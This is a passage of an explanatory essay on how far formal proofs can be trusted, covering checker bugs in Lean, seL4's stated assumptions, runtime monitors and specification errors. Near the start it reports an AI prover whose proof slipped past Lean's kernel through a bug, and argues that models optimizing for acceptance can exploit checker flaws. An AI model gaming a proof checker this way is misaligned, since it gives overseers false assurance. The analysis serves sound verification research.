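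This had already happened to a prover from the company DeepSeek by May 2025. Because of a bug in Lean, a proof that used an ordinary tactic in a particular way never reached the kernel, and Lean reported no error. Rute found this worrying because people had believed that only suspicious-looking code could bypass the kernel.

The author's incentives also affect how much a second checker helps. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument about honest mistakes, which get past both checkers only if they happen to hit a flaw in each. But an AI model optimizing for acceptance searches for a proof that both checkers accept, and that proof can exploit a different flaw in each, as the Collatz proof did. Checkers can also share a flaw, as lean4lean and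 nanoda each did with Lean's kernel.

Extra checkers still make it harder to get a false proof accepted. The Collatz proof needed two separate bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Lean's developers and the Mathlib community checked the Riemann proof with the official kernel and several other checkers, using an exported copy that contained no executable code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs are formal results too, so somebody has to check them and confirm that they apply to the compiled checkers. Lean's developers also run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench that compares checkers on valid and invalid proofs.

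Bailey, nanoda's author, replied to Rute that rechecking everything behind a proof suits a high-profile result but is too slow for AI training. Developers may therefore train a model against a weaker checker than the one they use on its final proofs. The stronger checker can keep false theorems out of the final results, but the model may still have learned tricks that produce invalid proofs.

### Proofs on paper

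No kernel has checked the proofs in most preprints and forum posts, and often no referee has read them either. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues note that in theory every step of a proof follows by a rule of logic, but in practice authors leave out whatever they expect their readers to fill in. Even determined referees can fail to check such a proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify it as a whole, and Hales turned to computer checking, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Short proofs can also be wrong, as Cullyer's hand proof about VIPER was.

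Ignoring every proof on paper would be unreasonable because, as Martyn Thomas said in VIPER's defense, it would rule out most of mathematics. But a reader should find out whether the author has written a full proof or only a sketch, and whether anyone else has worked through it and said so publicly. Upvotes and citations don't show this, because people can upvote or cite a theorem without checking it. Until someone has checked the proof, anyone who relies on the theorem should add "if the proof is correct".

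Paper proofs can also have the problem in Rute's example, because an author can give an ordinary word a technical meaning. Suppose a preprint proves that an agent is "safe", defined as never entering any of a listed set of states. Someone who repeats the headline without the definition is claiming a different theorem. A reader who works through the proof by hand may notice the difference, since the argument has to use the definition. Checking that a kernel accepted the proof won't reveal it, so people who rely on a machine-checked theorem have to study its statement separately.

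## Are the assumptions stated, and can anyone check them?

The first of the four tests requires the people who make a claim to state its assumptions, and somebody else to be able to check them. An assumption can meet one requirement without meeting the other. In the braking example, anyone with a tape measure could find out how far the camera sits behind the bumper, but nobody will if the engineers never mention the camera. An engineer might also state the assumption that the sensor will cope with all the weather the car will ever meet, but no amount of driving would confirm it. Who can check an assumption also matters, because a buyer can't inspect everything a chip manufacturer can.

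### seL4's published list

The seL4 project discloses its assumptions unusually well. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a web page for technical readers who need no background in formal verification. It has seven main items:

- Assembly code: the kernel contains about 340 lines of it on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware directly. The team assumes that these lines are correct. A programmer who knows the processor could read all of them.
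- Hardware: the machine behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions. An operator can watch the temperature and lock the door, but only the manufacturer is in a position to compare the chip's design with the model.
- Hardware management: processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, and recent address translations in a similar store. The model leaves both out, on the assumption that the assembly code manages them correctly. Checking this takes an expert with the processor's manual.
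- Boot code: about 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a consistent starting state. The team once proved an earlier version correct against a detailed specification. For the current code, a system builder has to rely on review and testing.
- Virtual memory: the kernel uses this hardware mechanism to keep programs out of each other's memory, and the team has verified that part. But the mechanism can also affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The team worked out by hand what the kernel must do to avoid trouble, and then proved that it does so. No software checks that they thought of every condition, and they tell readers "you have to trust us". Only someone who knows both the proof and the hardware could check their work.
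- Direct memory access (DMA): some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. Whoever builds the system can leave such devices out or verify their drivers.
- Side channels: for the confidentiality proof only, the team assumes that the hardware model includes every route by which information can leak. They add, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing.

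The seL4 project also lists the assumptions that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked the proof correctly, but advises readers to worry about the other assumptions first. It puts the list where people will come across it. When the firm Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, the project announced that the kernel isolates applications "under the assumptions listed here", with a link to the list.

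### Removing the timing assumption

The side-channel assumption is stated clearly but is false, so the confidentiality theorem does not cover leaks through timing. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) explains how such a leak works. Two programs, one of them a spy, take turns on a processor and share a cache. The spy fills part of the cache with its own data and waits while the other program runs. If that program uses memory that maps to the same part of the cache, it pushes out the spy's data. When the spy next reads its data, it can tell from the delay which part of memory the other program used, even though it never read that memory.

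An operating system can counter this by giving each program its own section of the larger caches. Programs have to share smaller caches and other internal state, so the system overwrites these with fixed contents whenever it switches programs. It then waits until a fixed time so that programs can't learn anything from the length of the switch. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, has built these mechanisms. But the group's *Time Protection* explains that complete protection is impossible on present hardware, because the operating system can't clear or divide up everything that affects timing.

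The group therefore wants processor designers to promise more. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Nils Wistoff and colleagues introduced an instruction, fence.t, that clears the vulnerable state and makes a switch take the same time regardless of what ran before. They implemented it on an open-source processor and an experimental version of seL4.

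The proof is unfinished. Work stopped when a grant ran out and restarted in 2025 with German government money. The team planned to have the abstract model of the kernel record every memory address the kernel touches, and to prove that these addresses always belong to the program being served. But *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that the record changes in more than 125 places where existing proofs rely on nothing changing. More than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired some. The team now fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside it. That proof is still in progress for the abstract model.

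The C code will need further work because it touches addresses that the abstract model doesn't mention. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) develops a method for this and demonstrates it on a small part of the kernel. No one has verified communication between isolated programs either. Even a one-way link can leak information back to the sender, because a program that only reads shared memory can push the sender's data out of the cache.

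A finished proof would still have assumptions. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026), Sison says that the timing proofs "rely entirely on a new hardware–software contract". But the contract would be an improvement, because it would replace an assumption the team knows to be false with specific claims about a processor. The company PlanV plans to verify that these claims hold for the hardware implementation of fence.t.

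### Once, continuously, on samples or never

Some assumptions, such as the position of the car's camera or the absence of DMA devices from a computer, need checking only before deployment and again whenever the system changes, for example after a garage replaces the camera. Another proof can sometimes establish an assumption. People who verify programs that run on seL4 assume that its system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, work in a certain way. Trustworthy Systems' *Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap* describes the group's ongoing attempt to prove those assumptions from the kernel's specification.

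Conditions that change during use need a monitor. The theorem about the car applies at 20 m/s or less, and the car can check its speed continuously with its speedometer. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a self-driving car must keep checking whether visibility, sensor confidence and road conditions are still within the limits under which engineers validated it, and must also work out what a change means for safety.

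Engineers test a detector on samples, which gives only an estimate of how often it works. To be 95% confident that the sensor detects a pedestrian at 43.3 m at least 99 times in 100, they need 299 independent trials without a miss, because a sensor that missed one pedestrian in 100 would have just under a 5% chance of passing them all. To show with the same confidence that it misses at most one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so engineers who tested in summer need some other reason to trust the sensor in snow.

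Finally, some assumptions are impossible to confirm. For example, finding a new side channel could disprove the claim that a hardware model includes every one, but years without a discovery wouldn't prove it. Such an assumption still belongs on the list, because a buyer can watch for news that it has failed.

### ModelPlex: deriving the check from the proof

Engineers who design a monitor by hand may forget to watch something the proof depends on. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that derives the monitor's conditions from the verified model and proves that they are sufficient.

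Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank that holds m litres. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the amount of water, x, and sets the net flow, f, in litres per second. It may choose any flow from −1, which drains the tank, up to (m − x)/ε. Even if the full ε seconds pass before the next measurement, the tank gains at most m − x litres, which is the room it had left. They prove that a tank that starts with between 0 and m litres always stays within those limits.

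This is a theorem about a tank in which the water changes at exactly the rate the controller sets. To find out whether a real tank behaves like this, the monitor compares each measurement with the one before and determines whether any run of the model could lead from one to the other. In the logic that Mitsch and Platzer use, ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) means that some run of the model α ends with the newly measured value x⁺. A computer in the field can't easily evaluate such a formula, which contains a differential equation. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, therefore transforms it into ordinary arithmetic before deployment and proves that the arithmetic is a correct test. For the tank, the conditions amount to:

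- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, with x and x⁺ both at least 0
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Here f⁺ is the flow the controller has just set and t⁺ is the time between the measurements. Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9.5 litres and ε is one second. The controller may add up to 0.5 litres per second, and it chooses 0.4. After a second the tank should contain 9.9 litres. If the sensor reads 10.1, too much water is coming in, and if it reads 9.7, the tank may be leaking. The monitor raises an alarm in both cases, even though a leak won't make the tank overflow, because the proof didn't cover leaking tanks.

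A real sensor will rarely read exactly 9.9, so Mitsch and Platzer extended the method to uncertain measurements in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018). Allowing for measurement uncertainty does not correct an inaccurate model, however. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) proves that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height, using a model in which the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The monitor derived from this model checks that the ball leaves the ground as fast as it arrived, and any real ball fails this check at the first bounce. A real ball does stay below its starting height, since each bounce is lower than the last, but this proof does not establish that.

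In ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback action will start in time, but they have to assume a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. They need this limit because the monitor detects a mismatch only at the next measurement, after it has happened. Without the limit, the fallback is just a best effort. The monitor can't establish the limit, because that would require predicting what the system will do next.

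The derived conditions also use exact real numbers, which processors can't generally handle. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) produced machine code for such monitors through a chain of proofs and tried it on commercially available robots. The method also needs a model made of explicit equations, but many AI developers instead train "world models", networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Zou points out that these often omit the operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds on which a safety claim depends, so engineers would have to supply them separately.

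### What published guarantees leave out

Few published guarantees come with a list like seL4's. Li and colleagues, who proposed the transfer rule, surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance, which includes monitors like ModelPlex. They recorded 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions behind them, explicit or implicit, along with anything the papers said about what happens when an assumption fails. They rewrote each assumption as a falsifiable statement and labeled it with one or more of 14 tags. They coded a 10–20% sample twice to check their consistency.

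Of the 637 assumption tags, 53.8% concerned modeling, such as how a paper simplifies the system or whether its model is accurate. External constraints, such as the behavior of other road users, accounted for 19.0%, physical conditions for 18.7%, and sensing and perception for only 8.5%. A theorem about a controller may reasonably take its measurements as given, so that small share isn't necessarily a fault. It is more worrying that perception assumptions made up a smaller share for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, because a car has to detect an obstacle before it can brake for it.

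Li and colleagues give a good example of an explicit sensing assumption. In a 2021 paper, Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay assume that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which an engineer can check by counting.

Many of the systems contained neural networks, but the papers rarely stated their assumptions about these networks. Most treated a network as just another part of the model, for instance as a smooth function. The few that stated an assumption usually gave a property that designers impose during training, such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in input. If a guarantee fails and the paper stated no specific assumption about the network, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible.

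The survey is better evidence about how researchers write papers than about how engineers build systems. Li and colleagues searched by keyword for papers with explicit guarantees, and they think their sample probably has too much work on modeling and too little on perception. That imbalance alone could have lowered the 8.5% figure. Their broadest tag, for system abstraction, accounted for 35.5% of the total and may include assumptions about sensors and networks. They also excluded research on security, scheduling and interaction with people. Authors short of space may also have left out assumptions that engineers check in practice.

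Li and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- say whether a guarantee depends on the system's starting state, and if so, describe the permitted starting states
- give limits for sensor noise, missing data and delay, and a minimum detection rate for safety-critical objects
- report numbers that describe the network, such as a Lipschitz bound or its calibration error
- separate the two places where chance enters a guarantee, the collection of data beforehand and the behavior of the system in use.

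For the last of these they offer a template:

Pr_D[Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over runs of the system, and the outer one is over the data that engineers happened to collect. In the pedestrian trials, α was 0.01 and δ was 0.05. A claim that the sensor is "99% reliable" leaves out δ, so a reader can't tell whether the claim is based on 300 trials or 30.

### Can a list of assumptions ever be complete?

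One could object that disclosing assumptions gives false comfort, because people can list only the problems they have thought of. The seL4 team was careful but still missed the piece of processor state through which Anna Lyons found a leak.

Software can produce a complete list of a machine-checked theorem's logical assumptions, because every hypothesis the theorem depends on must appear in its statement or among its axioms. But no software can list every way in which a real machine might differ from the model.

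An author can make the second list complete by adding an item broad enough to cover everything, as seL4 does by assuming that the hardware works as the model predicts. This assumption covers row-hammer, cosmic rays and hardware faults not yet discovered. But nobody can check it as a whole, and a buyer can't tell from it what to test. Specific items, such as the one about DMA, are much easier to act on, although a list of only these will probably have gaps. The seL4 team therefore use both, with separate entries for the areas where they already expect trouble.

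Even an incomplete list of assumptions helps critics if its items are falsifiable. They can attack the weakest item, as researchers have done with timing, or look for something that no specific item covers. After a failure, investigators can work out whether a listed assumption was false or the list needs a new entry. If the developers never published a list, they can always claim afterwards that the theorem wasn't meant to cover that case.

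## Does the proof cover the thing that runs?

Anyone who claims to have proved a deployed system correct assumes that the proof is about the thing that runs. Developers seldom list this assumption, although a program changes form several times before it reaches a user. Build options select parts of the source code, a compiler translates them into machine instructions, and other software calls the result. A proof is usually about one of these forms, and often about only part of it. The verification boundary is the line between what a proof covers and what people take on trust.

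### Ways to connect a proof to an artifact

A proof is most strongly connected to the program that runs when it is about the machine instructions themselves. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a way to produce such proofs for software libraries, starting from a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to a library. The researchers prove, rather than test, that the harness ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without memory errors or failed assertions. Their model describes RISC-V processors and Linux processes, not a programming language, so the proof doesn't depend on a compiler translating the source correctly. It does depend on real processors and operating systems behaving as modeled. It also covers only the calls that the harness makes, so a program that uses the library differently gets no guarantee.

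The seL4 team uses refinement, a proof that a more abstract description allows every behavior of a more concrete one. Their chain starts with an abstract specification of what the kernel does. A more detailed design specification refines it, the C code refines the design, and in some configurations the binary refines the C code. The team proves security properties of the abstract specification, and the refinement proofs establish that those properties also hold for the code. VIPER's designers planned a similar chain but never finished it.

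The two ways to prove that a binary matches its source code are to verify the compiler once, for all programs, or to use an ordinary compiler and check its output each time. The developers of the C compiler CompCert used the first method for most of its stages, and the seL4 team uses the second with GCC. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that applies the second method one step earlier, where the C code is generated. Engineers write runtime monitors in the language Copilot, which generates C code from them, and CopilotVerifier checks that code against the original. The tool relies on the compiler Clang to read the C code, and users have to make sure that a different compiler, version or set of flags doesn't change the program's meaning.

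Developers can also generate the deployed code from what they verified. For HACL\*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, developers wrote and verified the algorithms in the proof language F\*, and a tool then translated most of them into C. The trusted base includes the translator and any handwritten code around its output.

Other teams translate in the opposite direction, from ordinary source code into a proof language, so that programmers can keep their usual tools. The proof is then about the translated code. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined one such translator, hax, which turns Rust code into F\* in 35 phases. He wrote five programs that compile, pass their functional tests and translate without warnings, but contain security gaps that the translated version either hides or cannot express.

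The weakest way to connect a proof to running code is to prove something about a model and then test whether the code agrees with the model. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) does this for software that controls what AI agents may do, comparing a proved specification with the running system on more than 70,000 random inputs and reporting no remaining disagreements. An earlier comparison exposed a real defect within 188 inputs, so the method does find bugs. If the inputs were independent, the result gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 23,000 such inputs would cause a disagreement. That bound doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random. The paper is wrong to say that seL4's published verification claims rest on the same standard of evidence, because the seL4 team proved the link between specification and code.

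This ranking considers only how close a proof gets to the artifact, not how much it proves. The theorem in *Pre-QED* is about a binary but mainly rules out crashes and memory errors, whereas seL4's theorem about C code describes everything the kernel does.

### seL4's listed configurations

The seL4 kernel runs on many kinds of computer, but its proofs hold only for particular configurations. Klein (2025) explained why in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*. C programmers often use build options to include or remove code. A tool called the preprocessor makes these changes before compilation, and the seL4 team's proofs start from its output. For example, a kernel for several processor cores checks which core a task is on, and a single-core kernel omits that check. Each combination of options therefore produces a different program to verify. Klein put the number of possible kernels at 1,099,511,627,776,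 which is what 40 yes-or-no options would give.

His team is making the proofs less dependent on these choices. They replace some of the preprocessor's deletions with ordinary "if" statements, so that one proof can cover both cases and the compiler still produces the same binary. They also name numbers that differ between machines, such as the highest interrupt number, and prove results that don't depend on the exact value. By 2025 every Arm platform that seL4 supported had some verified configuration, up from three platforms a year earlier.

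"Some verified configuration" can mean different things, however. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, system initialization and binary correctness for the Sabre Lite, a board with a 32-bit Arm processor. Suppose a buyer wants a Raspberry Pi 4B instead. According to seL4's *Supported platforms*, the proofs for this board are those of the 64-bit Arm configuration. *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness for that configuration but not binary correctness, so the buyer has to trust the compiler. If the buyer turns on support for all four of the board's cores, even the proof about the C code no longer applies. The seL4 project acknowledges that developers have found defects in the multicore version.

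Even a careful project can have trouble keeping such a list current. A May 2026 copy of the configurations page lists the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm as in progress, although Klein reported in 2025 that it was complete. The page lists binary correctness only for the Sabre Lite, but Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also claims it for 64-bit RISC-V processors. Anyone who relies on the RISC-V result should ask the team which configuration and version it covers.

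### Where verified systems have failed

If proofs work as advertised, bugs in verified systems should be concentrated outside the verification boundary. Researchers have tested this prediction several times.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for crashes and differing results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's errors came from its front end, which was unverified at the time. In its verified optimization stages, they found none of the kinds of errors they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, they could no longer make the development version of CompCert produce wrong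 code, despite using about six years of processor time.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three systems that coordinate several computers over a network: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. On a mailing list for safety engineers, José Miguel Faria thought that a quoted excerpt from the study might mislead readers, so he posted more of the text in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

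The history of HACL\* fits the same pattern. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the library has about 135,000 lines of generated code and another 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect it to particular platforms. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code that handles byte order on different processors. The unverified C was little more than 1% of the library, so its size doesn't explain why it had so many of the bugs. Bhargavan helped lead the project, so this is not an independent audit.

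The most recent test used an AI model to look for bugs. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original data. Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code. He then asked it to find vulnerabilities. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), he reports that Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 executions in total. It found two bugs, both outside the proofs:

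- Lean's runtime software, which every compiled Lean program uses, calculates how much memory an array needs by adding 24 bytes to its length. If the requested length is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more than that. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug.
- lean-zip's archive parser believes whatever size a ZIP file declares. A tiny file that claims to contain several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

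Nobody had proved any theorem about the archive parser, yet Gopinathan describes the stripped-down program, which included the parser, as "purely the verified code". The runtime bug is more serious because it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is weaker evidence that the code always compresses correctly, because most of the tools Claude used detect crashes and memory errors, not wrong output.

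### The dispute over libcrux

In these cases the verified code held up well. A dispute in 2026 raised the separate problem that outsiders may not be able to tell what the developers have verified. Cryspen, where Bhargavan is chief research scientist, had advertised its cryptographic library libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting data on two kinds of Arm computer. On processors without special instructions for the hash function SHA-3, the library used an unverified substitute that was wrong.

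Nadim Kobeissi, whose firm Symbolic Software audits cryptographic code, then looked for more bugs in libcrux and in a related library, hpke-rs. His preprint *Verification Theatre* (2026), which he has revised repeatedly, discusses thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, an error in byte order, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a message counter in hpke-rs went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library would reuse values that must never repeat. In Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), he also describes a verified decryption function that correctly returned an error when someone had tampered with a message, but the unverified code that called it crashed on receiving the error.

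The other four were in specifications and proofs. The simplest concerns ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later recovers approximations of them. The recovered value of y should be

⌊(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

where the 2^(d−1) makes the division round to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification had 1,664 in its place, apparently copied from the formula for compression. With d = 4, it therefore turned 0 into 104. The program itself used the right formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, it didn't fail because the build settings told the proof checker to accept that module without checking it.

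Kobeissi found a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, are always 0 or 1. The build skipped the lemma's module by default because it was on a list of slow modules, but Cryspen's status table listed the module's correctness proof as complete. Kobeissi searched the repository for anything that turned on the full check and found nothing.

Secondary accounts give the paper's classification of these failures in different words. In the summary by Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, the five types are:

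- instructions on a particular processor behave differently from the model of them
- code that calls a verified function omits a required check or mishandles an error
- a specification is consistent but leaves out something that users need, such as a rule that each message has only one valid signature
- code that assembles verified parts into a larger function uses them in the wrong order or passes the wrong variable
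- the specification or proof is itself wrong, often because nobody ran the proof checker on it.

In Cryspen's published reply to the first set of findings, Bhargavan wrote that not all of libcrux is verified, that its repository documents which parts are, and that users also have to trust the compiler, the translator and the system libraries. He took personal responsibility for the SHA-3 bug and explained that the machines he had tested the code on never ran the faulty part. He also wrote that no bugs had been found in the verified code so far. The same day, Kobeissi published the errors in the specifications and the lemma.

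Whether those errors contradict Bhargavan depends on what "verified code" means. In both ML-KEM specification errors that Kobeissi described that day, the code that runs was correct, so the errors did not expose users to a bug. But if nobody had checked the proofs for those modules, Cryspen had no grounds for calling them verified. Bhargavan also wrote that the team must reverify all the code in the repository before accepting any change. That is hard to reconcile with Kobeissi's search, unless Cryspen ran the full check somewhere else.

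Kobeissi and Cryspen were in open conflict, and both sell services in this field. Kobeissi says that Cryspen blocked his account, closed his proposed fixes, accused him of bad faith and then adopted the fixes. A Cryspen security advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits him with first reporting two of the issues it fixed. What he says about the company's motives deserves caution, but the code is public, so readers can check his technical claims, and checking the decompression error takes only a line of arithmetic.

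Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same five types of failure in both, but he thought Amazon managed them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon says it has verified only portions of its library, reruns the proofs on every change, and keeps a machine-readable record of what it has verified on which platforms. Amazon's proofs also have limits. For instance, *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* explains that the team ran its proofs for fixed input sizes, chosen to exercise every branch of the code.

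Kobeissi's count of nine and four shows that a proof can fail to protect users even when it would have been easy to check. He was looking for failures at the boundary, so we can't use the count to estimate how bugs are distributed in verified libraries generally.

### Drawing the boundary of a product

*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a check of how much of a system had been formally verified. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the firm Nethermind had verified 62 of the processor instructions that SP1 imitates. Gunton and a colleague at the Ethereum Foundation checked each theorem and found complete, correct proofs for 51. For the other 11, the proof had gaps, the theorem was missing or misstated, or the theorem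 excluded by assumption cases that the official standard allows.

The exact version of SP1 also mattered. A standard test suite exposed a bug in a jump instruction in version 6.0.2, in a case that the theorem had excluded by assumption. According to a comment beside the theorem, the assumption could be proved for a newer version of the code. Succinct fixed the bug in version 6.1.0, but Gunton did not update the proofs. Nobody had recorded which version of SP1 the proofs were about.

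A reader who wants to do the same for another product can start with these questions:

- Which files do the proofs cover? The developers of the SymCrypt library mark verified Rust code with the word "verify" in the source, as *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes. Their interface to C programs is outside the boundary. It is also worth searching the build scripts for settings that accept a module without checking it.
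- Which build options and which compiler do they assume? The seL4 project publishes a configuration file for each verified kernel, and a user who changes an option may be building a kernel that nobody has verified.
- Which processors do they cover? *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports the verification of a library for about $467 in AI costs, but only of its portable version. The faster versions, which use special processor instructions, are not covered, and libraries often choose the fastest version available.
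- Which inputs do they cover? lean-zip's theorem stops at a gigabyte, and the proofs in *Pre-QED* at 64 MB.
- Which release are they about, and does someone rerun them on each new one? Gunton recommends that developers record the exact versions of both the product and the standard, and rebuild the proofs whenever the relevant code changes.

Most buyers won't read build scripts, so developers have to publish what the proof covers. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* for a product called Jolt labels the evidence for each layer with one of four words. "Proven" means a proof assistant derived the claim from the exact machine instructions in its model. "Checked" means a tool compared two files, for example byte by byte, and would have rejected a mismatch. "Tested" means someone tried selected examples, and "trusted" means the claim depends on the assumption that the component works.

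## Was the specification checked against what people wanted?

A proof can cover the exact program that runs and still establish the wrong property. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of whole numbers into ascending order. Call the list that the program receives *in* and the list it returns *out*, and let |out| be the length of the returned list. A natural first specification is:

for every i with 0 ≤ i < |out| − 1: out[i] ≤ out[i+1]

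This means that no number may be larger than the one after it. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, note that many newcomers to verification make this mistake: the specification never mentions *in*. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no neighboring numbers to compare. So does a program that always returns [1, 42, 100]. The full specification needs a second condition:

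multiset(out) = multiset(in)

A multiset is a collection in which repetitions count but order doesn't, so the program must return the same numbers, each as many times as it received them. If the programmer compared ordinary sets instead, a program could turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and still meet the specification.

A specification can also be too strong. If the programmer writes out = in as the second condition, no program can satisfy the specification for an unsorted list. The proof will fail, so somebody will notice, although they may waste time looking for a bug in the program. When a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and there is no warning.

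A better proof wouldn't fix a mistaken specification, because a proof only establishes that a program meets its specification. To check the specification against the programmer's wishes, a verifier would need a formal statement of those wishes, which would be another specification and could contain the same mistake. People can only gather evidence that a specification is right, a process called specification validation.

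### Reading, running and proving

Experts usually check a specification by reading it. Developers argue that this is feasible because specifications are much shorter than programs and proofs, and a reader who knows the field may notice that a whole requirement is missing. But in January 2022 the company Notional Finance found a double-spending flaw in a verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) that was already in use. Manual inspection hadn't revealed that part of the specification was vacuous, meaning that it held without constraining the program. Reviewers may also disagree about what a specification is for. *Not All Specifications Are Created Equal* (2024), an experience report on introducing verification to smart-contract developers, found three popular views on this among experienced professionals and warned that such differences can leave gaps in what a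 team verifies.

Another method is to test the specification on example inputs, each with one output it should accept and one it should reject. The input [3, 1] with the output [ ] quickly exposes the faulty sorting specification, and a similar test would have caught libcrux's decompression formula, which turned 0 into 104. Property-based testing generates many such examples automatically. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that this method flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

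Engineers can also try to prove consequences they expect the specification to have. Goldweber and colleagues call these spec-testing proofs. For example, a sorting specification should reject [42, 500] as the answer for [42, 1, 500]. If a faulty specification accepts that answer, an attempt to prove the rejection fails. A failed attempt isn't conclusive, because the verifier may just need more help, so the next step is to try to prove the opposite. Here that proof succeeds, which confirms the error. The researchers wrote 70 spec-testing proofs for variations of five small specifications in which they had planted errors, and found every error. Only 21 of the proofs needed manual help, which averaged less than two lines.

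They also used the method on QBFT, a protocol by which computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. QBFT's specification describes what a malicious computer can do. The researchers tried to prove that such a computer could take signatures from one kind of message and forward them in another. They couldn't, because the specification wrongly ruled it out. When they corrected this, the safety proof for the whole protocol failed. The specification was also too permissive in two ways. It let a malicious computer use honest computers' signatures that it had never received, and it let even an honest computer propose a block that already carried a full set of signatures. The original proof had succeeded because the errors canceled each other out.

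### Vacuity and mutation

The statement "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if a car's speed can't be negative, even a car with no brakes satisfies the specification "the car brakes whenever its speed is below zero." A vacuity check looks for conditions that can never apply.

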